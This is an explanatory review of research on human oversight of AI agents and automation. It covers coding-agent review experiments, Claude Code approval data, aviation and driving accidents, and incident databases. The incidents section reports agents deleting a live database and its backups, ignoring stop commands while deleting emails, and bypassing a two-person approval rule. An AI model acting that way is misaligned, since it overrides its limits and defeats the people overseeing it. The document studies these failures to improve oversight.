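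| Merge duplicate tags | Ends up treating "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 |
| Add up each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 |

The function that totals members' charges should add approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The faulty version also leaves out refunds. If a member pays £40 and gets £40 back, the total should be zero, but the function returns £40.

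A participant who reruns the supplied example, or asks the agent to check its code, may see nothing wrong. Testing a cancelled charge is a better check, but the test passes because the faulty function handles cancellations correctly. To expose the defect, the participant has to test a refund or notice the mistake in the code. They then have to realise what the result means and repair the function.

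Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks:

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the supplied checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the actual defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
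| Fixed it after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed it in another way | 2 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. Most of these participants did some extra checking, so the main problem was knowing what to check. Someone writing the function might think about refunds because they have to decide how to treat them, while a reviewer has to think of them unprompted. Some participants asked the agent to write the tests, but an agent that has misunderstood a requirement may repeat the misunderstanding in its tests.

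Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Part of this difference is the time it takes to repair a defect. Extra time also didn't guarantee a fix. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the class-times task, but only one of the 12 participants fixed it, while they spent 6.1 minutes on the charges task and nine fixed it.

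More skilled programmers fixed a larger share of their silent defects. The six self-described beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect.

Participants also improved during the experiment, fixing 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they were better at recognising what the checks revealed. One participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. Reviewers at work rarely get such prompt feedback, because often nobody knows about a silent defect until it causes trouble.

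The results don't include how often participants wrongly changed correct code, so they can't show whether the improvement came from greater sensitivity to errors or just greater suspicion.

### Confidence as a guide to detection

Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 (79%) of the 43 cases in which they failed to fix a silent defect. In the first three tasks, average confidence was 4.3 when they had fixed the defect and 4.1 when they hadn't, so an employer would learn little from asking reviewers whether they are sure. Participants' confidence barely changed after they saw their results.

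Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at least when comparing the same person across tasks. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect but not the other, and rated their checking 0.9 points higher on average for the one they fixed. However, they gave the ratings afterwards, so finding a defect could itself have convinced them that they had been thorough.

A larger experiment also found that confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. AI models had written the assertions to help people check code without reading all of it. Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and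 their confidence was about 4 out of 5 either way.

The programmers also rejected 26% of the correct assertions (false alarms). These figures give a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.6, much lower than the 1.6 of the radiologists who acted as second readers in Sossavi and colleagues' study. The programmers were often guessing, and they tended to accept the assertions.

Explanations didn't help. Participants were more confident when an assertion came with an incomplete explanation than with none, but they were no more accurate and may have been less so. Unlike in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, more experienced programmers were no more accurate than less experienced ones. This may be because judging a dense logical statement is an unusual task even for professionals.

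### After a visible failure

From interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues suspected that an obvious error can make people pay attention again. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When a correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9%). A failure may make people vigilant, and one success may be enough to undo this, but these results don't establish either.

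The evidence for that is thin. The 11 cases came from only six people, and different positions had different tasks, some much harder than others. The difference remained after an adjustment for task difficulty, but that adjustment was based on few cases. The published totals also imply 14 fixes after a visible failure, while the two groups add up to 13. If the missing fix belongs in the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18%.

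This explanation also fits poorly with the results from before the visible failure. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the failure. If their extra vigilance had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about that level, but it dropped to 9%. A correct task may make people more trusting than they were at the start, but with so few cases, chance is at least as plausible.

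### Checking a web agent's answers

Reviewers of a finished task often have a record of the agent's steps as well as the result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) examined how useful such records are, through three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

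In the initial study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping basket and believed it, although the basket contained only two.

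Participants complained that the log was long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three kinds of summary with people checking tasks the agent had already finished. The summaries were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a specification listing what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. But each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People also took longest with the specification.

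In the final study, a more careful comparison, twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. They had the ordinary log and screenshots for all eight. For four of the answers, they also had a specification that marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted and linked it to the relevant evidence.

| | Ordinary record | With the specification |
|---|---|---|
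| Judgements that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small gain in accuracy seems to have come from rejecting fewer correct answers rather than from catching more errors. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either version, but rejected two correct answers with the ordinary record and none with the specification. The specification helped them find errors faster, but also made them more confident about the errors they missed.

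The study had 12 participants, so these results are all uncertain. The true effect on accuracy could be anywhere from moderately harmful to very helpful, and the time saved could be due to chance. The increase in confidence is based on 11 missed errors with each version. Participants could search the web, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the records.

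Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) found a similar result in *HANSEL* with another way of presenting the evidence. Their tool reopens the web pages that an agent relied on, with the agent's filters and search terms still in place. Fourteen people worked faster with it on the tasks they got right, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly.

### Why a reasonable process misled reviewers

In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' comparison of summaries, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's approach looked sensible. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Often the steps were logical, in that the agent had gone to a suitable website and looked for the right kind of information, but it had made a mistake in carrying out one of them.

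A reasonable-looking process is weak evidence that an answer is right, because wrong answers often have one too. Suppose that 70% of an agent's answers are right, and that the process looks reasonable for 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable process raises the chance that an answer is right from 70% to only about 73%. If the reviewer instead uses a check that 95% of right answers but only 10% of wrong ones would pass, an answer that passes has about a 96% chance of being right. In the aquarium task, such a check might be looking up the child's price on the official website.

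The flowchart made this problem worse because it showed the plan but left out the details where the errors were. The specification directed attention to the result, but it relied on the agent's own account. The researchers prepared it by hand and gave a requirement a green tick even if the log wrongly recorded that the agent had met it. They suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. The bookkeeper would have the same problem with a payment marked "account number verified" if the agent had compared the number with the forged invoice.

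A record also can't easily show what the agent failed to look for. One participant noted that people can retrace the agent's path but can't use it to check other sources. Participants in the final study often checked the arithmetic, or whether the screenshots matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

Reading the full record of a run might reveal more. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model analyse 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The typical error occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents seldom acted on it. A human reviewer could in principle use this evidence, but would have to find it. Zhang, Hwang and Nam examined 96 runs by web agents and found that only about a quarter of the steps mattered for checking the answer.

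### Learning to program with or without AI

Skill helped in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people still acquire such skill when AI helps with the work. They asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could use an AI chat assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

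The developers who had used AI averaged about half of the 27 available points, 4.15 fewer than the others, who averaged about two-thirds. The developers with AI weren't significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging, the skill most relevant to reviewing, probably because the typical developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to resolve them, while the typical developer with AI ran into only one.

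The average hides large differences between people who used AI in different ways:

| How the developer used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
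| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. The developers who left the debugging to the AI scored lowest and were the slowest. This suggests that people who keep doing the thinking themselves can use AI without losing much understanding.

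Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned who used AI, but not how they used it. People who delegated everything may have been less interested in learning from the start, and Anthropic, where Tamkin works, cautions in its summary that the styles of use may not have caused the differences in scores. The researchers also grouped the styles as high-scoring or low-scoring after seeing the quiz results, so some of the difference between the two groups comes from the sorting itself.

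The trial lasted about an hour, and participants took the quiz immediately afterwards. The quiz measured how well people learned something new, so it doesn't show whether experienced developers lose existing skills, as Bainbridge feared. Shen and Tamkin expect the harm to be greater with agents, which require even less participation than a chat assistant.

### How far these results apply to real work

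These experiments show that people miss many errors when they review finished work, but they don't show whether people would miss fewer in another position. Dissanayake's study had no group that wrote the functions by hand, and people also leave defects in code they write themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin's controlled study had no group that watched the agent at work. Shen and Tamkin compared working with and without AI, but they measured understanding, not the detection of an agent's errors.

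The participants were also reviewing work that wasn't theirs. Developers who know a program well may know which requirements are easy to break, and they have more to lose from a defect. One of Dissanayake's participants said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more otherwise. But the functions were short enough to read in full, which is often impossible with a large change to a real program.

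Errors were also far more common in these experiments than they would be with a good agent, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

Agents have improved quickly, and many could now write these short functions correctly. Fewer errors would then reach the reviewer, but those could be harder to find. An agent that runs its own tests can fix visible failures before anyone sees them, so a larger share of the remaining errors will be silent. If those errors are more like the class-times error than the ignored refunds, the 39% average is too optimistic. Agents also take on longer and harder work, where fewer reviewers have the skill to recognise a mistake.

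Agents can also review each other's work. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on real bugs. People had found half of these bugs before the code became part of the program and half only afterwards. The best model's top five findings included 80% of the bugs found before that point and 64% of those found later. An AI reviewer could therefore reveal many defects that would otherwise go unnoticed, although a person may still have to decide which of its findings are real.

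## What usage records, interviews and accident reports show

Researchers can count the errors people miss in an experiment because they planted them, but nobody has a complete list of the errors that occur at work. However, experiments rarely last longer than a few hours, and only field evidence covers people who have overseen a system for months and bear the consequences if it fails.

### From approving to interrupting

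Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records of Claude Code use from late 2025 and early 2026. The agent asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from the user's message until the agent stops, typically about 45 seconds.

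Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action in advance (a "gate", in Baum and Laux's terms), while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong (a "switch"). A less flattering interpretation is that people tire of the approval requests and stop checking.

The rise in interruptions is the best evidence against fatigue, but it is weaker than it looks. Users who approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, while users who have turned approvals off have to interrupt, so some of the additional interruptions may just replace refusals. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions classified by Claude itself, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user had received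 enough help or wanted to do the next step personally.

A rough calculation suggests that the change of position doesn't fully explain the rise in interruptions. Suppose people interrupt at one rate when they approve each action and at another when they don't, regardless of experience, and all sessions have the same number of turns. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% as auto-approval rises from 20% to 40% of sessions, people would have to interrupt 1% of turns when approving each action and 21% when not. Such a large gap seems unlikely, so experienced users probably also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks or can better tell when the agent is going wrong.

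People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten, so the figures don't prove that experience changes behaviour.

### Commands approved, plans rejected

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. The company takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading.

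A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of whether reviewers are paying attention. If 10 of 1,000 commands are bad, a reviewer who refuses all 10 and 20 harmless ones approves 97%. A reviewer who refuses 30 at random also approves 97%, but usually misses all 10 bad ones. The case for fatigue depends more on Anthropic's planted-command test, in which paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

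The figure for plans shows that users of the same product do sometimes object. A user who rejects a plan may prefer another approach rather than have found an error. But people can judge a plan more easily because they know what they want. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, estimates that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's study were likewise weakest at checking how the automation carried out an instruction.

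Users have also turned off many of the approval requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

Fatigue and a sensible change of strategy can both be part of the explanation. If a later check can still limit the harm, people who catch few dangerous commands lose little when they stop approving commands individually, and they may gain by spending that time on the plan or the result. Requiring approval beforehand matters most for irreversible actions, which Anthropic's February study estimated were 0.8% of the actions taken by agents built on its models.

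Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode included a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This suggests that human approval lets more harm through than auto mode's automated check, but users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. Auto mode could also look safer simply because the safety system flagged more harmless sessions in that mode.

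The main weakness of usage records is that an error nobody noticed usually leaves no trace in them. In the study of 400,000 sessions, for example, the strictest measure of success requires evidence such as passing tests, saved code or the user's confirmation, but a program with an undetected defect can have all three. The study does show that expertise helps once a problem is visible. In sessions with errors, failed tests or complaints, people the classifier rated as experts met this strictest measure 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices.

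### What developers say they check

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom used coding agents every day. The developers rarely watched the agents at work, and when they looked at a log they mostly skimmed it. They put their effort into preparing the work and reviewing the code afterwards. To prepare, they wrote instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, agreed a plan with it and divided the work into small pieces.

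This doesn't fit well with the idea that experienced users actively monitor agents, but a person can interrupt an agent without following its work. Some of the developers suspected a problem when the agent took unusually long or a conversation dragged on, and slowness was also a common reason for interruptions in Anthropic's records. A delay can help people notice that an agent is stuck, but it won't help them catch an error the agent makes quickly, such as entering a wrong account number.

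The developers used several shortcuts when reviewing finished code. They treated a good plan as evidence that the agent had followed it, although Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a sensible-looking process often misled reviewers. They relied on passing tests, which don't reveal silent defects. They skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd. They also checked unfamiliar work least, because they tended to trust the agent with it. One developer had released a feature in a programming language learned within the past month, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

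Several people described feeling increasingly distant from the code. One said their understanding of it was "very surface level" because someone else had written it, and they had struggled even to change the font size. When they asked the agent to fix a mistake, they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed something else. These accounts fit Kaber and Endsley's theory of passive processing.

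The developers checked the code more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would ask how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes meant only for a demonstration. Under the theory of rational inattention, people should vary their checking in this way.

Interviews can explain why people choose a position, but people can't report errors they never noticed, so the interviews don't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviewees gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier not to watch them work. Someone who leaves an agent running overnight may need other methods.

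### Colonoscopies before and after AI

Bainbridge predicted that people would lose skills that automation no longer required them to practise. The best-known clinical evidence comes from a study of colonoscopies in Poland that Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. At the end of 2021, four centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the live video. The doctor still moves the camera and decides what to remove, so the AI takes over only part of the search.

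After the introduction, the centres used AI on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies without AI in the three months before and the three months after:

| | Patients | Patients with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The drop from 28.4% to 22.4% is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.009), and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. If the earlier rate had continued, doctors working without AI would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

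The study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. For example, the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The patients may also have had fewer adenomas, which the study can't rule out because it counted only the adenomas doctors found.

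The detection rate in colonoscopies with AI is another reason for caution. Trials have generally found that such AI increases detection, yet doctors using it found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before it was introduced. That difference could be chance, but it could also mean that something other than a loss of skill lowered detection in colonoscopies both with and without AI.

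Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less actively when the AI was off. If so, they might recover quickly after a reminder or a few weeks without AI, whereas a loss of skill would probably take longer to reverse. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to randomise when each centre introduces AI and follow the same doctors for longer.

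### The Uber crash in Tempe

Accident reports can reconstruct what a person could see, sometimes to a tenth of a second. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The operator in the driver's seat was on the loop, and was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

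| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looked down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detected the pedestrian, whom the software classified as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car left a curve, which brought the pedestrian into an attentive driver's normal view |
| 1.2 | The software recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
| 1 | The operator looked up |
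| 0.2 | An alarm sounded |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

The software kept reclassifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. After each change it ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms and to let the operator take over, but the system didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

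The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding and still avoid the crash. That is a short time, since the average takeover in Zhang and colleagues' collection of driving studies took 2.72 seconds. But braking slightly too late to avoid the crash would still have reduced the force of the impact.

After looking down, this operator had no realistic chance of preventing the crash. Phone records show a television programme was streaming throughout the trip, and the operator spent 34% of the driving time looking towards the phone. The NTSB calls such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, which fits that explanation, but people also look at their phones when they drive ordinary cars, so one crash can't show how much the automation contributed.

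Uber had also removed other chances to catch the error. About five months earlier, it had reduced the crew from two operators to one. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during self-driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. A camera recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the videos.

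For the same reason, nobody knows how often operators looked away without consequence. This operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash, and nothing happened. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

### Four minutes on Air France 447

The pilots of Air France flight 447 had much more time than the operator in Tempe. On 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night on autopilot. Two co-pilots were at the controls because the captain had left the cockpit. According to AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, which moved them from on the loop to in the loop.

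The pilots of Air France flight 447 noticed the problem quickly. About 11 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, one of them said they had lost the airspeed readings, according to the French accident investigation agency BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). But the pilot who was flying had pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, slowed down and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

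The crew therefore detected the first failure but never diagnosed the second. They had evidence of the stall, including the warning and the rapid loss of height, but some of it was misleading. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers treated the reading as invalid and silenced the warning, although the aircraft was still stalled. The warning sounded again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

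The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection and didn't identify the stall either. A newcomer can sometimes break a crew's fixation on a wrong explanation, but the captain hadn't seen how the aircraft got into this state and had less than three minutes to work it out.

The evidence is mixed on whether automation had left the pilots unable to fly by hand. The co-pilots had little practice in doing so at high altitude. But the BEA also examined earlier flights on which similar aircraft had lost reliable speed readings while cruising, and those crews had kept control, although many hadn't followed the official procedure. Automation may still have done harm, but a sudden return to manual control usually ended well even in this situation.

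### Missile warnings in 2003 and 1983

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The people involved held different positions in the two cases.

On 23 March, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado and killed both people aboard. The crew decided whether to fire, so they were in the loop. Their system displayed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming towards them. The Tornado didn't answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. They also lacked a direct link to their headquarters, which could have told them more about nearby aircraft, and their training hadn't focused on recognising false alarms. Nearly everything they knew about the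 target came from the system whose classification they had to check.

On 2 April, a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how the system had reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The crew were on the loop, and a commander ordered the launchers made ready, apparently as a precaution. But the battery was in automatic mode, so the order removed the crew's last chance to decide whether to fire, and the battery fired once the launchers were ready.

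The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army trained its crews to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in an area with some 60 Patriot units, giving the batteries perhaps millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Even a very reliable system would make some mistakes at that scale. The report doesn't establish how many misidentifications crews noticed and corrected.

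Stanislav Petrov faced a similar decision on 26 September 1983, as duty officer at a Soviet command centre that received satellite warnings. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov correctly told superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the warnings. Petrov couldn't launch anything, but the centre's report to the chain of command had to go through him.

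Unlike the Patriot crew, Petrov had reasons for doubt that didn't depend on the warning itself. An American first strike with only five missiles made little sense, ground radar hadn't confirmed the launches, and he knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable. He also had more time, because a missile from the United States would have taken almost half an hour to arrive. His report had no fixed deadline, though every minute he spent thinking would have left the leadership less time to respond.

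Petrov's case shows that a person in the loop can stop a machine's error even under extreme pressure, but a single correct decision isn't enough to tell how reliable that safeguard is. Petrov may have been good at telling false alarms from real attacks, or simply reluctant to report an attack, and later put the odds that the alarm was real at about fifty-fifty. The account also relies heavily on Petrov's own recollections, which became public only in the 1990s.

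Hindsight makes the Patriot crew look careless and Petrov look wise. The crew would have seemed alert for firing within a minute if the object approaching the battery had been a missile, and Petrov's reasoning would have seemed like wishful thinking if the five launches had been real. Hindsight also swayed the anaesthesiologists in Woods and Cook's example. It would be fairer to ask what someone with the same screen, training and time would usually do, but we can rarely learn that from an accident report.

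### Hundreds of incidents with AI agents

A larger collection of cases avoids relying on a single dramatic one. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 incidents from two public databases. They use a broad definition of an agent that includes many chatbots. They classified an incident as low autonomy if the person took part in each of the agent's contributions, and as high autonomy if the agent took the lead. Four of their twelve categories concern what happened once something had gone wrong:

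| What went wrong | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| The failure was visible, but too late to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| Nobody could effectively undo or correct the harm | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |

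An incident can belong to several categories. A typical undetected error at low autonomy was a false statement in a finished text, such as the invented references in a report that Deloitte wrote for the Australian government. At high autonomy, a coding agent wrote a security check that blocked authorized users and let unauthorized ones in. More than 170 applications went online with the flaw.

A stop button may be of little use if an agent acts too quickly for anyone to intervene or if the stop commands fail. One coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another case, a director at Meta noticed an agent deleting emails from the director's inbox in time to save some of them, but repeated stop commands sent from a phone failed. The director had to run to a computer to end the process, and by then the agent had deleted more than 200 emails.

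Requiring approval doesn't help if the agent can get around it. At Amazon, an agent fixing a bug inherited an engineer's access rights and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It then deleted and rebuilt part of a service, which was unavailable in mainland China for about 13 hours.

The most striking difference in the table is that people noticed 22% of the high-autonomy incidents too late, but only 1% of the others. This is plausible because an agent can complete many actions before anyone looks. But Wang and colleagues caution against inferring anything from the size of such differences. The databases depend mostly on press reports, which favour severe and unusual cases. The incidents also span ten years, and most of those with high autonomy are recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer products.

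The two groups also don't correspond to being in the loop and on the loop, because the high-autonomy group includes agents whose plan a person approved in advance, agents that a person watched, and agents whose user saw only a summary afterwards. The table therefore can't show which of these people detect more errors.

### The errors that people caught

A more basic problem is that every collection of accidents leaves out most of the errors that someone caught. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 errors in payments that a bookkeeper has to approve, and the bookkeeper catches 90% of them. The agents make another 100 errors in payments that the bookkeeper only watches, and the bookkeeper catches half. The company's incident file will contain 100 errors from approved payments and 50 from watched ones. Anyone who sees only the file might conclude that approving payments is more dangerous than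 watching them, although the bookkeeper caught a much larger share of the errors when approving.

Unreported successes can also bias the comparison in the other direction. If a bookkeeper refuses a payment before it is sent, there may be nothing to report, whereas stopping one partway through creates a problem that someone has to explain. Counts of near misses would help only if people recorded them equally often in both positions.

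Even records of AI agent failures lack the details needed to assess oversight. Wang and colleagues note that neither of their databases records how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it took after the last human input, or whether a checkpoint existed. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) found a similar gap in 63 research papers and other public documents about agents. Of these, 37 gave clear information about monitoring records, but only 6 did so about where a person or rule could stop the agent, and only 2 about how to recover from a wrong action. The developers may have built such controls without describing them. But an investigator who doesn't know when someone could have stopped an agent can't tell whether the overseer missed an error or never had a chance to catch it, even with a full record of the agent's actions.

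## Trials of ways to improve detection from a distance

Accident records rarely have enough detail to show what would have helped an overseer. Experiments can test this by changing how distant overseers work and counting the errors they catch. Most of these experiments used simple simulations or X-ray images, and very few used the work of AI agents.

### Handing the task back for ten minutes

People who monitor an automatic system while doing other work often miss its failures. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested whether briefly doing the monitoring by hand would help. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel for three half-hour sessions while an automatic system monitored the engines. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes.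 In another group, only people who had missed too many of the system's failures took over. A control group left the engine monitoring to the system throughout.

All the groups detected few of the system's failures in the first 40 minutes. Two groups then did ten minutes of manual work, after which both detected significantly more failures than the control group.

*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) gives figures for an experiment of the same design with 18 people. Before the intervention, they detected about 35% of the system's failures. The report gives the benefit as "about 62%", which could mean the new detection rate or the relative improvement. If it means the relative improvement, the rate rose to about 57%. Experienced pilots, who detected more failures to begin with, also improved.

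The benefit faded with time. In another experiment, people took back the monitoring twice, half an hour apart, and their detection rate stayed above its earlier level.

These experiments don't show why manual work helped. It may have made people feel more involved, or reminded them what a malfunction looks like. Someone who monitors by hand also sees every malfunction, including those the system would have handled, and may learn that malfunctions are common. If so, showing people more errors might work as well as having them do the task by hand.

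The manual spell also has a drawback, because the system stops helping. Suppose the system catches 90% of malfunctions and the person catches 35% of the rest, for a combined rate of 93.5%. During the ten manual minutes, the person works alone and catches 75%. Afterwards, the person catches 60% of what the system misses, which raises the combined rate to 96%. That gain of 2.5 percentage points would have to last about 74 minutes to make up for ten minutes at a rate 18.5 points lower. An employer could avoid most of this loss by keeping the system running in the background and having it raise an alarm only if the person misses something.

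Switching too often may also do harm. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, people or the computer could automate a steering task for two minutes at a time, and performance was worse in sessions with more switches. The result is preliminary, and people may have switched more because they were struggling.

For the bookkeeper, the equivalent remedy would be matching some invoices by hand every week. The experiments make this plausible, but they lasted hours and used a task that people learn quickly, so an employer can't learn from them how much manual work would preserve a skill over several years.

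### Planting errors for people to find

Airport screeners search X-ray images for weapons that are almost never there. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, a system that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that many countries require it. When screeners spot an inserted weapon, the system immediately tells them it was inserted. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners in the United States whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

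Planting fake errors makes errors more common, which should make people readier to flag one. Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose 10 of 1,000 payments are bad. A reviewer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 who wants to make as few mistakes as possible catches about one of them. If the employer adds 100 fake bad payments, 10% of the payments the reviewer sees are bad. A reviewer who adjusts to this will catch between four and five of the ten real errors, but will also query about 18 good payments.

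Planted targets might also improve sensitivity by making people search more thoroughly. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer of the objects in each image and decide sooner that there is nothing to find.

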